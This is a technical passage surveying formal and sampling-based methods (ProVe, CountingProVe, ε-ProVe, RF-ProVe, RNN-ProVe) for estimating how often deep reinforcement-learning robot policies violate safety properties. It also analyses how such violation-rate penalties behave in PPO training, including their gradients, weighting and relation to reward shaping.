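| CartPole | 75.5% in 32.37 s | 76.47% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1% in 85.42 s | 76.51% in 12.2 s | 75.63% in 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 78.7% in 656.47 s | 85.02% in 260.23 s | 90.08% in 66 s |

Each percentage is the share of the unsafe set that a method found. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe are faster because they rely partly on random samples. The survey lists their errors as up to 0.5%, compared with 0% for PREMAP.

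PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as exact enumeration on VCAS, but it gives only a lower bound on the violation rate, which doesn't limit how unsafe the policy could be. If a policy had a true violation rate of 40%, a set that covered 90.8% of the violations would put the rate at only 36.3%. An upper bound requires a set that provably contains every violation. The survey describes a method for finding such a set, INVPROP, but notes that it scales poorly to large policies.

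### How large a network can be

The annual VNN-COMP competition is a good guide to what verifiers can handle. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%). It proved that the property held in 1,982 of them and found violations in the other 1,182. Verifiers that combine linear bounds with splitting on a graphics processor also performed best in the 2025 edition, which is described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

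The 94% figure overstates how easy it is to verify large networks. Almost a third of the questions concern two small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, while only 18 questions concern the largest network, which has 138 million parameters. A deliberately simple program, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the questions.

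| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty because the size of the input region also matters. Verification questions about images usually allow only small changes to a given picture. For the vision Transformers, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. Many ReLUs then stay on the same side of zero throughout the region, so the verifier can treat them as linear. The front-obstacle property, by contrast, covers a twentieth of all possible inputs. The safety certificates are the closest match in the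 table because their properties must hold over the whole state space. Their networks are also among the smallest.

Another benchmark, ReLUSplitter, shows directly that size isn't the only obstacle. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive, which makes the same property harder to verify. Current tools also can't always settle questions about image classifiers trained with provable bounds in the loss. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions about six such classifiers, and on 14% of those about the hardest one.

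A proved result is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. To help catch these errors, one benchmark translates 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks. Rounding is another problem, because verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers run the network with limited precision. The organizers eventually want to require verifiers to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

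Vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are far beyond this range. OpenVLA, an openly available example, has about seven billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGGNet-16. It is also a Transformer, which is particularly hard to verify. The vision Transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and the α,β-CROWN team simplified them because the standard versions were too difficult to verify. The survey lists Transformer policies as an open challenge because attention is not piecewise linear and because the policies process histories of varying length.

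A camera-based policy also has no input that directly measures the distance to an obstacle, so the front-obstacle property cannot be written as an interval on one input. One competition benchmark handles this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. It puts an image generator in front of the controller, and the combined network, with about 203,000 parameters, has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A region over these inputs is easy to write down, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may return others.

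## Estimating the violation rate fast enough for training

A training program that penalizes violations has to measure the violation rate repeatedly, because every update changes the policy. In the comparison by Marchesini and colleagues, ProVe took about 157 seconds per evaluation, so 10,000 evaluations would take about 18 days. They therefore replaced the proof with random sampling, which takes about nine minutes for the same number of evaluations.

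### The sampling algorithm

The algorithm takes the network, the robot's current state, the list of safety properties and a number m of inputs to draw for each property. It then works as follows:

1. Add an output layer that subtracts the forbidden action's score from the score of every action.
2. Find the properties whose input region contains the current state.
3. Draw m random inputs from each of these regions.
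4. Run the extended network on all the inputs and count those on which the policy chooses the forbidden action.
5. Divide the count by the total number of inputs drawn.

In the earlier example with scores 3, 1 and 2, the algorithm draws a single input, which is a violation, so it estimates a violation rate of 100%. With one input, the estimate can only be 0% or 100%.

Suppose m is 100 and the robot has one obstacle close in front and another close on its left, so two properties apply. If the policy drives forward on 30 of the inputs from the front region and turns left on 50 of the inputs from the left region, the estimate is 80/200, or 40%.

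The current state is used only to determine which properties apply. The samples come from the whole region, so a robot 0.01 from a wall gets the same estimate as one 0.04 away, apart from sampling error. If no property covers the state, there is nothing to sample, and the last step would divide zero by zero. The pseudocode has no rule for this case, but a penalty of zero is the natural choice.

Each sample requires one run of the network, so the estimation time doesn't depend on how tightly a verifier can bound the action scores or how many pieces it would have to split the region into.

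### How close the estimates come

Marchesini and colleagues also tried larger samples on the ten networks from their comparison with ProVe:

| Property | ProVe | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in front | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
| Obstacle on the left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
| Obstacle on the right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
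| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
| Time | 157 s | 0.053 s | 0.056 s | 0.060 s |

The reported average error, relative to ProVe's mean, is 0.69% with 100 samples and 0.47% with 10,000. These errors correspond to differences of 0.53 and 0.36 percentage points. Computation time hardly increases with the number of samples because the hardware processes them in parallel.

Averaging over ten networks hides most of the error in a single estimate. If a network's true violation rate is 76%, estimates from 100 samples have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so results of 72% or 80% would be common. The paper reports spreads of only 0.1 to 0.6 points for its 100-sample estimates. Those spreads are too small for one estimate on each of ten networks, so the figures are probably averages over repeated draws.

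Chance could explain the gap of 0.53 points, because the mean of thirty estimates (ten networks and three properties) with 100 samples each has a standard error of about 0.8 points. With 10,000 samples each, the standard error is about 0.08 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the remaining gap of 0.36 points. All nine estimates in the table are also below ProVe's figure.

ProVe's figures are therefore probably a little too high. This would happen if ProVe counted pieces still undecided at its finest resolution as violations. Marchesini and colleagues do not report how they treated these pieces. Rerunning ProVe at a finer resolution would test this explanation, because the excess should shrink with the pieces. If the explanation is correct, the estimate from 10,000 samples is closer to the true rate than ProVe's figure, although only ProVe's figure is a proved upper bound.

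### What a sample guarantees

Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use sampling to compute the penalty, but describe their approximation as having "probabilistic guarantees", which the 2023 estimate lacked. A simple way to obtain such a guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. If v is the true violation rate and v̂ is the estimate from m samples, then for any margin e

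P(|v̂ − v| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, which gives

e = √(ln 40 / 2m)

The margin of error on the estimated violation rate is 13.6 percentage points with 100 samples, 4.3 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 10,000. Making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. The margin doesn't depend on the number of sensors or the size of the network, so 10,000 samples give the same margin for a robot with thirteen inputs as for one with a single input.

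The inequality has to hold for every possible violation rate, so it is conservative. When the true rate is 76%, about 95% of estimates from 100 samples are within 8.4 percentage points of it. This is still too imprecise for choosing between similar policies. If one policy has a violation rate of 20% and another 25%, estimates from 100 samples each will rank them in the wrong order about one time in five.

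The noise matters less during training. The policy doesn't change while the program collects a batch of runs, so all the estimates for one property in that batch measure the same rate. If the robot spends 200 steps of the batch in the region and the program draws 100 new inputs at each step, the average of all 20,000 samples is within about 1 point of the true rate with 95% confidence. The program could also draw all 20,000 at once and use the result for the whole batch, which would save most of the computation.

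An estimate of 0% does not show that a policy is safe. If the true rate is v, all m samples are safe with probability

(1 − v)^m

If the violation rate v exceeds 0.03%, the chance that 10,000 random samples contain no violations is below 5%. Finding none therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. With 100 samples, the limit is about 3%. More samples lower the limit but never bring it to zero, and showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion samples. Suppose the one-sensor robot drove forward only at distances between 0.02 and 0.02001. Its violation rate would be 0.02%, and 10,000 random inputs would miss the interval about 14% of the time.

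The confidence level also applies to each estimate separately. If a program makes 10,000 estimates at 95% confidence, up to 500 can be expected to miss by more than the margin. For all 10,000 to fall within the margin with 95% confidence, each may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/10,000. This widens the margin for 100 samples from 13.6 to 25.4 percentage points.

Each guarantee covers only the network that produced the samples, so it no longer applies after the next update. Even a small change to the weights can greatly change the violation rate. If an update changes the one-sensor robot's score for driving forward from 100d − 3 to 100d − 2, its violation rate rises from 40% to 60%. A finished policy therefore needs a new sample or a proof, which is why Marchesini and colleagues ran ProVe on their policies after training.

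### Combining sampling with a verifier

CountingProVe is the randomised algorithm that Marzari and colleagues published together with their exact count. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate of the whole region. It starts by trying to count the violations exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second. If that fails, it samples some violating inputs, splits the region at their median along one input, and chooses at random which side to keep. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count in time. After s splits, the estimate is

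2^(s − β) × (violation rate in the piece) × (the piece's share of the region)

The constant β is a small safety factor. Marzari and colleagues set it to 0.02, which lowers each estimate by about 1.4%.

The one-sensor robot breaks its rule between 0.03 and 0.05, so the median violation is at 0.04. The piece below 0.04 makes up 80% of the region and has a violation rate of 25%, which gives an estimate of 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40% before the safety factor. The piece above 0.04 makes up the other 20% and is all violations, so it also gives 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 40%. If the samples had misplaced the median at 0.045, the lower piece would give 60% and the upper piece 20%, but the average would still be the correct 40%.

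This holds for any choice of splits. Each violating input has a probability of 2^−s of remaining after s random choices, so multiplying by 2^s corrects for the loss on average. The safety factor then lowers the average slightly below the true rate. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, a single estimate is too high with a probability of at most 2^−0.02, or 98.6%. Because this limit is so weak, the algorithm repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the lowest result. The bound fails only if all 350 estimates are too high, which has the probability of at most 2^−7 mentioned earlier. A poor split can therefore make the lower bound loose but doesn't affect the guarantee. For the upper bound, the algorithm applies the same procedure to the safe inputs.

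The proof assumes that the count in the final piece is exact. Marzari and colleagues used ProVe for this step, so if ProVe counts undecided pieces as violations, the lower bound could be too high. Their results for the three two-input networks show no sign of this, since the exact rate was inside the interval each time.

CountingProVe took about two hours on networks with five inputs, four hours on the aircraft networks and five hours on a network with ten inputs. Its intervals for the violation rate were roughly 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points wide. Plain sampling is faster and gives narrower intervals. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ran a million random inputs through an aircraft network in about 0.6 seconds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of that size estimates the violation rate to within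 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence.

### Locating the safe inputs

A violation rate doesn't show where the violations are, so Marzari, Corsi and colleagues developed ε-ProVe, which returns a list of boxes it labels safe. It splits the region as ProVe does but uses samples instead of interval propagation. In the experiments, it drew 3,500 random inputs from each piece. If all of them are safe, it labels the piece safe, and if all are violations, it labels the piece unsafe. Otherwise it halves the piece and tries again, down to a minimum width ε.

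A piece labelled safe can still contain violations that the samples missed, but the guarantee limits how many. If more than 0.5% of a piece were unsafe, the probability that 3,500 random inputs would all be safe is below 0.995^3500, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 pieces, the probability that any piece labelled safe exceeds the 0.5% limit is about 0.02%, below the 0.1% that the paper allows.

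The boxes therefore give an upper bound on the violation rate. For one of the two-input networks, they covered 78.50% of the region. At least 99.5% of that volume is safe, so the violation rate is at most 21.9%. The exact count gave about 21%, but took 234 minutes instead of 0.4 seconds.

The method is much slower on a robot navigation network with 22 inputs and five actions. It took 60.6 seconds to find 545 boxes that covered 64.72% of the region, while testing a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimated safe share of 67.59%. At a minute per evaluation, 10,000 evaluations during training would take about a week. On a second navigation network, all the samples were safe and ε-ProVe returned the whole region as a single box. The samples only support a safe share of at least 99.5%, but VeriNet, a formal verifier, confirmed that there were no violations.

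Marzari, Corsi and colleagues also prove a minimum for the share of the safe inputs that the boxes cover:

((k − 2)/k)^d

Here d is the number of inputs, and the formula applies if the safe set can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long. The share is above zero only if k is at least 3, so ε can be at most a third of each input's range. The theorem also requires ε^d to be larger than the tolerated error of 0.5%. With five inputs, (1/3)⁵ is only 0.4%, so at this error level the theorem is useful for at most four inputs. For the 22-input network, the evidence for good coverage is therefore the comparison with random sampling.

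Repeated halving can also produce a very long list of boxes. On the Dubins Rejoin task, ε-ProVe returned 4,929 boxes before it ran into memory problems. A robot that searches such a list before every movement needs a short one. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduced RF-ProVe to reduce the number, and it needed only 136 boxes for the same task:

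| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 | 122 | 15 |
| CartPole | 66 | 72 | 22 |
| LunarLander | 97 | 440 | 42 |
| Dubins Rejoin | 1,002 | 4,929 | 136 |

RF-ProVe looks for inputs with a chosen property, either that the policy breaks the rule or that it obeys it. It draws 20,000 random inputs, records which have the property, and trains many small decision trees on random subsets. Each tree divides the region into boxes by comparing one input variable at a time with a threshold. RF-ProVe takes the boxes in which every sample has the property. If a box has too few samples, it draws more from that box and discards the box if any of them lacks the property.

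For a box to be at least 99.5% correct with 99.9% confidence, the number of samples must be at least

ln 0.001 / ln 0.995 ≈ 1,379

The check reduced the share of the boxes' volume that was wrong from about 3.5% to 0.3% on both LunarLander and Dubins Rejoin.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. If RF-ProVe tests a hundred boxes, the probability that it accepts at least one with more than 0.5% error can be as high as 10%. Its guarantee is therefore weaker than ε-ProVe's, which covers all the boxes together. RF-ProVe's measured errors were still within the limit.

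If RF-ProVe searches for violations, the volume of its boxes, after subtracting the permitted error, gives a lower bound on the violation rate. If it searches for safe inputs, the volume gives an upper bound. RF-ProVe also has a theorem on how much of the set the boxes cover, but for four inputs and the tree depth used in the experiments, the theorem requires more than a billion training samples, and the experiments used 20,000. The coverage percentages given earlier were therefore measured on separate random samples.

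In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe both methods as giving up soundness for speed and compact results. The methods are better suited to analyzing finished policies than to computing a training penalty, which needs only the violation rate.

### Policies with memory

All these methods assume that the policy's action depends only on its current input. A recurrent network has a memory, a set of numbers that it updates at every step, so the same sensor reading can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. Estimating how often such a policy breaks a rule requires sampling memory states as well as inputs.

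Drawing these memory states at random gives misleading results, because most combinations of values never occur when the policy runs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this with a method called RNN-ProVe. The method records which memory states occur in which situations during training, then trains a classifier to recognise memory states that are possible in a given situation. To test a policy, RNN-ProVe fixes the current observation, draws up to a million random memory states and keeps those the classifier accepts. The estimated violation rate is the share of accepted states in which the policy chooses a forbidden action.

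They tested this on simulated navigation in grids of different sizes, and compared it with a much slower verifier-based calculation that also excludes impossible memory states:

| Grid | Verifier-based calculation | All random memory states | RNN-ProVe | RNN-ProVe's stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 points |
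| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 points |

On the smallest grid, treating impossible memory states as possible raises the estimated violation rate more than sixteenfold. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would still include impossible states. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds on each grid, while the verifier-based calculation took 223 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the next. On the largest grid, RNN-ProVe's margin of error is larger than its estimate, so the result is compatible with a violation rate of zero.

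Marzari and Marchesini also applied the method to pairs of simulated agents that have to push a box together. They tested whether each agent chooses to push when it is in front of the box, and reported the violation rate for the worse of the two, which was 1.18% on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid.

The stated margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate and two allowances for limited sample sizes, both from Hoeffding's inequality. In the paper's example, a margin of 5 points with 99.9% confidence consists of 1 point for the classifier's errors and 2 points for each allowance. This takes about 10,400 examples to check the classifier and as many accepted memory states to test the policy.

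Adding the classifier's error rate in this way may understate its effect. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier misclassified 1.64% of the examples in its check and accepted about 13% of the random memory states. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of all random states, these would make up about an eighth of the accepted ones, and the violation rate could be off by much more than 2.61 points. Using the classifier made little difference on the smallest grid, where the exact set of possible memory states was known. The verifier-based calculation there gave 1.44% with the exact set and 1.43% with the classifier.

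The classifier also learns only from memory states that occurred during training, so it may reject states that the robot could reach later. RNN-ProVe currently works only with discrete observations, so a designer would have to round laser sensor distances to a limited set of values before using it on a robot with those sensors.

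## Subtracting the violation rate from the reward

To lower the violation rate during training, Marchesini and colleagues subtract a penalty Z from the reward. Their objective is

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Z ]

where E is the average over runs and Z is the estimated violation rate. The reward is 1 for reaching the target. At every other step it is the distance gained minus a small constant β, which encourages short routes.

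The formula applies the discount factor γ to the reward but not to the penalty, and it doesn't settle whether the program subtracts Z once per run or at every step. Since Z depends on the robot's state, the program has to compute it step by step. The simplest way to do this is to replace each reward r with r − Z, and standard PPO code then discounts the difference:

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − Zₜ) ]

With γ at 0.99, discounting reduces a penalty 100 steps away to 37% of its size. Marchesini and colleagues suggest studying separate time horizons for reward and safety in future work.

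### One training step

At each step, the policy samples an action and the simulator returns the reward r and a collision signal. If a penalty is due, the program estimates Z by running the current policy on random inputs from the relevant regions, then stores r − Z in place of r. After a batch of runs, PPO uses the stored rewards to update the policy and its value network, which predicts the return. For the next batch, the program estimates Z again using the updated policy.

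The papers differ on what triggers the penalty. The algorithm of Marchesini and colleagues estimates the violation rate for any state inside a property's input region, whether or not the robot collides. Elsewhere in the same paper, the program uses the collision signal to compute the penalty. CROP, the method of Marzari and colleagues for collecting properties during training, computes Z only when the collision signal is positive, from properties built around the state just before the collision. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) also describes the 2023 method as estimating the violation rate "after each collision". The published experiments therefore probably used the collision-triggered version.

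The difference affects the comparison with an indicator cost. Suppose the one-sensor robot, whose violation rate is 40%, approaches an obstacle at a top speed of 0.015 per step and starts to turn only when it is 0.017 away, which is too late.

| Distance | Action | Indicator cost | Z at every step in the region | Z only after a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.047 | forward | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
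| 0.032 | forward | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.017 | turn, then collision | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the program computes Z at every step in the region, the first penalty comes two steps before the collision. A robot slow enough to turn away in time would also receive this penalty, so it could learn from it without ever colliding. This version fits the argument that indicator costs force a robot to visit many unsafe states.

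Like the indicator cost, the collision-triggered penalty is zero until a collision occurs. It differs only in size, because a policy that makes the wrong decision across most of the region receives a larger penalty per collision than one that fails in a small part of it. The violation rate reflects the policy's decisions in neighbouring states, but it reduces the whole region to one number. PPO receives a penalty of 0.4, for example, but not the information that the faulty decisions lie between 0.03 and 0.05.

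### Penalty or constraint

The main alternative is to set a limit on the expected cost:

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ limit

Here c is usually an indicator cost. The Lagrangian method trains the policy on the reward r − λc and adjusts the weight λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − limit))

With a limit of 5, a measured cost of 8 and a step size η of 0.01, λ rises by 0.03. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and shrinks when the cost is below it. As Marchesini and colleagues note, the result resembles a penalty. The main difference is that the algorithm sets the weight.

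They give several reasons to prefer a fixed penalty. It works with value-based algorithms, which learn the value of each action and have no separate policy to constrain. It leaves every policy available, whereas a constraint rules some out and can hinder exploration. A constraint with a badly chosen limit can also make training too permissive or too restrictive. Finally, constrained methods usually train a second value network to predict future costs. This network needs many unsafe experiences if the cost is sparse, and it becomes outdated if the cost depends on the current policy.

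Avoiding a second value network is a smaller advantage of the penalty than it seems, because PPO's ordinary value network then has to predict the penalized return. If an update lowers the violation rate from 60% to 40%, this network still predicts the old penalty until further training corrects it.

A constraint's limit has a clearer meaning than a penalty's weight, because a designer can decide how many collisions per run are acceptable but has no obvious way to decide how much reward a 1% violation rate is worth. The Lagrangian method also adapts to the scale of the reward. If the designer doubles all rewards, λ can double too, while a fixed penalty has half as much influence relative to the reward. Neither method guarantees that a particular run will be safe, since the limit applies to an average and the algorithm may fail to meet it.

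A designer could use the violation rate as the cost in a constraint. Marchesini and colleagues instead compare PPO with a violation-rate penalty to Lagrangian PPO with an indicator cost. These methods differ in both the signal and how training uses it, so PPO with an indicator penalty is the better comparison for judging the violation rate. They also set the Lagrangian method's cost limit to the average cost of PPO with the indicator penalty, so Lagrangian PPO had no incentive to reduce its cost below that limit.

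### The gradient of a penalty that depends on the policy

An ordinary reward depends on what the robot does, but the violation rate also depends directly on the network's weights, because it measures what the policy would do throughout the region. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a general formula for objectives in which the weights affect both the actions and the reward itself. Marchesini and colleagues do not apply it to their penalty, but the derivation is short.

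Let θ be the network's weights, p(τ) the probability of a run τ under the policy, and f(τ) the run's penalized return. Both p and f depend on θ, so the product rule gives

∇ Σ p(τ) f(τ) = Σ f(τ) ∇p(τ) + Σ p(τ) ∇f(τ)

Since ∇p = p ∇log p, both sums are averages over runs. The simulator's behaviour doesn't depend on θ, so ∇log p(τ) reduces to the sum of ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the run, where π is the policy's probability of the action it took. In f, only Z depends directly on θ. The gradient is therefore

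E[ f(τ) · Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] − E[ Σ γᵗ ∇Z(sₜ) ]

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which trains the robot to avoid states where it receives penalties. The second term, the direct gradient of Z, changes the policy's decisions inside the region, including on inputs the robot has never encountered.

If the program subtracts Z as a plain number, the second term disappears. Treating a value as a constant in this way is often called "stop gradient", and Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019) mark such values with a tilde in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*. Marchesini and colleagues appear to use only the first term. Their algorithm returns a count divided by the number of samples, they describe no derivative of it, and they list needing no additional gradient steps as an advantage.

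A choice between two routes shows what this omits. On the short route, the one-sensor robot spends one step at a distance of 0.02 from an obstacle, and its return before penalties is 1. The detour stays outside the region and returns 0.9. At 0.02 the policy correctly turns, but Z is still 0.4, because the policy would drive forward between 0.03 and 0.05. Let q be the probability of taking the short route, and write the score for driving forward as 100d − c, with c currently at 3. The violation rate is then 1 − c/5. If q and c are separate weights and the choice of route is the only random one, the expected return is

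0.9 + q · (0.1 − Z), where Z = 1 − c/5

The derivative with respect to q is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so training makes the short route less likely. The derivative with respect to c is q/5, or 0.1 if the robot takes each route half the time. Raising c would correct the faulty decisions, but this derivative comes entirely from the direct gradient of Z. If the program treats Z as a constant, c stays at 3. The robot then learns to take the detour and stops incurring penalties, but its violation rate is still 40%.

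Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study problems of this kind, in which the policy changes its own rewards. They call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal for the rewards it produces. They prove that repeated optimization reaches such a policy for a regularized version of the problem, under assumptions about the environment. Always taking the detour with c at 3 is stable in this sense, because the short route would return only 0.6. But it isn't the best policy, because with c at 5 the violation rate is zero and the short route returns 1. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to find the best policy rather than one that is only stable.

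Adding the direct gradient would not always be enough to find it. The derivative q/5 shrinks as the robot takes the short route less often, and reaches zero when the robot stops taking that route. The short route becomes the better choice only when c exceeds 4.5, so training would have to raise c above that value before the derivative reaches zero. The program could avoid this by adding the violation rate to the training loss at every update, even if the robot has not entered the region.

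Treating Z as an ordinary reward can still lower the violation rate. If a slow robot at 0.047 turns, it may leave the region at once, while driving forward keeps it there for two more steps and adds another 0.8 in penalties. PPO therefore makes turning more likely at that distance, and the network may generalize this to nearby distances. Z doesn't depend on the action taken at 0.047, so turning is better only because it reduces later penalties. In the collision-triggered version, driving forward is worse because it makes a collision more likely, as with an indicator cost.

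### Why differentiating the count does not work

The direct gradient can't be recovered by differentiating the sampling algorithm's count. Suppose the program always tests the one-sensor robot at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.045:

| c | True violation rate | Violations among the five samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 48% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 40% | 40% |
| 3.4 | 32% | 40% |
| 3.6 | 28% | 20% |
| 4.4 | 12% | 20% |
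| 4.6 | 8% | 0% |

The true rate falls by 20 percentage points whenever c rises by 1, but the count stays the same until the policy changes its decision on one of the samples, and then it jumps. Its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. With 10,000 samples, the jumps would be smaller and more frequent, but the count would still be flat between them.

Drawing new samples every time doesn't help either. The average of many such counts approaches the true rate, but the average of their derivatives is still zero. Schulman and colleagues explain that taking the derivative inside an average is valid only if the function is continuous in the weights, which rules out step functions.

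One remedy is to replace each yes-or-no result with the probability that the policy assigns to the forbidden action. If the one-sensor robot's policy converts its scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function, the probability of driving forward is

1 / (1 + exp(c − 100d))

At c = 3, the average over the five samples is 41.5%, with a derivative of −0.168. The true rate has a derivative of −0.2, so even five samples give a useful direction. But the average also includes the probability of driving forward on inputs where turning scores higher, which is not part of the violation rate.

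### Choosing the weight

Since the violation rate lies between 0 and 1, it can easily outweigh the reward for progress. Suppose each step brings the robot 0.02 closer to the target and β is 0.001, the step cost Amir and colleagues used. An ordinary step then earns 0.019, so a single penalty of 0.4 cancels the reward for about 21 steps.

A robot may be able to reach a target close to a wall only by spending ten steps in the region. If we ignore discounting, a trip with 50 steps of progress followed by the reward of 1 earns 0.95 + 1 = 1.95. If the program subtracts Z at every step in the region, the penalties add up to 4, which leaves −2.05. A robot that stands still outside the region for all 500 steps of a run loses only 0.5, so standing still is better.

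A weight w on the penalty changes this result. The trip is worth making if

1.95 − 4w > −0.5

which means w must be below about 0.61. The weight also has to be high enough to matter. If another target has a short route with ten steps in the region and a detour that takes 30 steps longer, the detour costs an extra 0.03. The robot prefers it only if 4w exceeds 0.03, so w must be above 0.0075. A weight of 0.1 would work for both targets, while the published objective, which has no separate weight, corresponds to w = 1.

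The upper limit also changes during training. At a violation rate of 76%, the average for the networks Marchesini and colleagues saved during training, ten steps in the region incur a penalty of 7.6 at w = 1. Once the rate has fallen to 5%, the penalty is only 0.5, and the trip to the wall has a return of 1.45. But a robot that has already learned to stand still may never discover this. Starting with a small weight and raising it as the policy improves reduces this risk. Marchesini and colleagues mention a term that adjusts the importance of the penalty over training, but do not use it in their main experiments.

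The right weight also depends on when the program subtracts Z. In the collision-triggered version, the program subtracts nothing over the ten steps if the robot doesn't collide, and 0.4 for a single collision. A weight tuned for one version can therefore be far too high or too low for the other. Changing the reward can have the same effect. Amir and colleagues multiplied the distance gained by three, which would make the reward for an ordinary step 0.059 instead of 0.019.

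### Whether the best policy stays the same

Marchesini and colleagues also argue that a penalty can potentially leave the optimal policy unchanged, although they exempt navigation because safe policies avoid obstacles. They cite the theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an added reward preserves the optimal policy if it has the form

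F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to every state, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Over a whole run, the added rewards cancel out:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, so it can't change which policy is best. For example, if Φ is −0.4 inside the front-obstacle region and 0 outside, and γ is 1, the robot loses 0.4 when it enters the region and gets it back when it leaves.

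The violation penalty doesn't have this form, because the robot loses 0.4 for every step in the region or every collision and never gets it back. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the claim in general.

The claim is true if one of the original best policies never incurs a penalty. That policy stays optimal because subtracting penalties can't raise the return of any other policy. This condition holds if the fastest route to every target avoids the regions, or if the best policy obeys the rule throughout each region it enters. In the collision-triggered version, the best policy only needs to avoid collisions.

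Navigation tasks often fail to meet this condition. In some of the arenas that Marchesini and colleagues built, the robot can earn more reward by driving straight through obstacles than by going around them. A penalty that preserved the optimal policy would then preserve this behavior. The penalty in these arenas is meant to change the optimal policy, so preserving that policy is not an advantage.

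Added rewards are often trainable functions themselves, which the original theory of reward shaping didn't cover. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such rewards into a potential-based form that provably preserves the optimal policies. In two small simulated tasks, this prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the conversion to arbitrary reward functions in tasks that consist of separate runs.

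Applying this kind of conversion to the violation rate could guide the robot early in training, but it would not discourage violations that increase the original return. The designer would need to add a fixed penalty for collisions to the original reward. That penalty would determine how much safety matters in the final policy, and the violation rate would only help the robot learn faster.

### Lower penalties without more safety

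The penalty can fall for several reasons, and only some of them make the robot safer. The robot may have become passive, like the one that turns on the spot, and in Marzari and colleagues' CROP experiments it also has the option of standing still. The step cost β discourages passivity, but it wasn't enough in the example where the target is close to a wall. Measuring the success rate alongside the violation rate reveals such a policy.

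The robot can also learn to avoid the regions without improving its decisions there, like the one-sensor robot that learned to take the detour. This helps as long as the detour stays open. If a moved obstacle forces the robot onto the short route, it will make the same faulty decisions in the region as before. The average penalty during training doesn't show this problem, but the violation rate of the finished policy does, because it covers the whole region however rarely the robot enters it.

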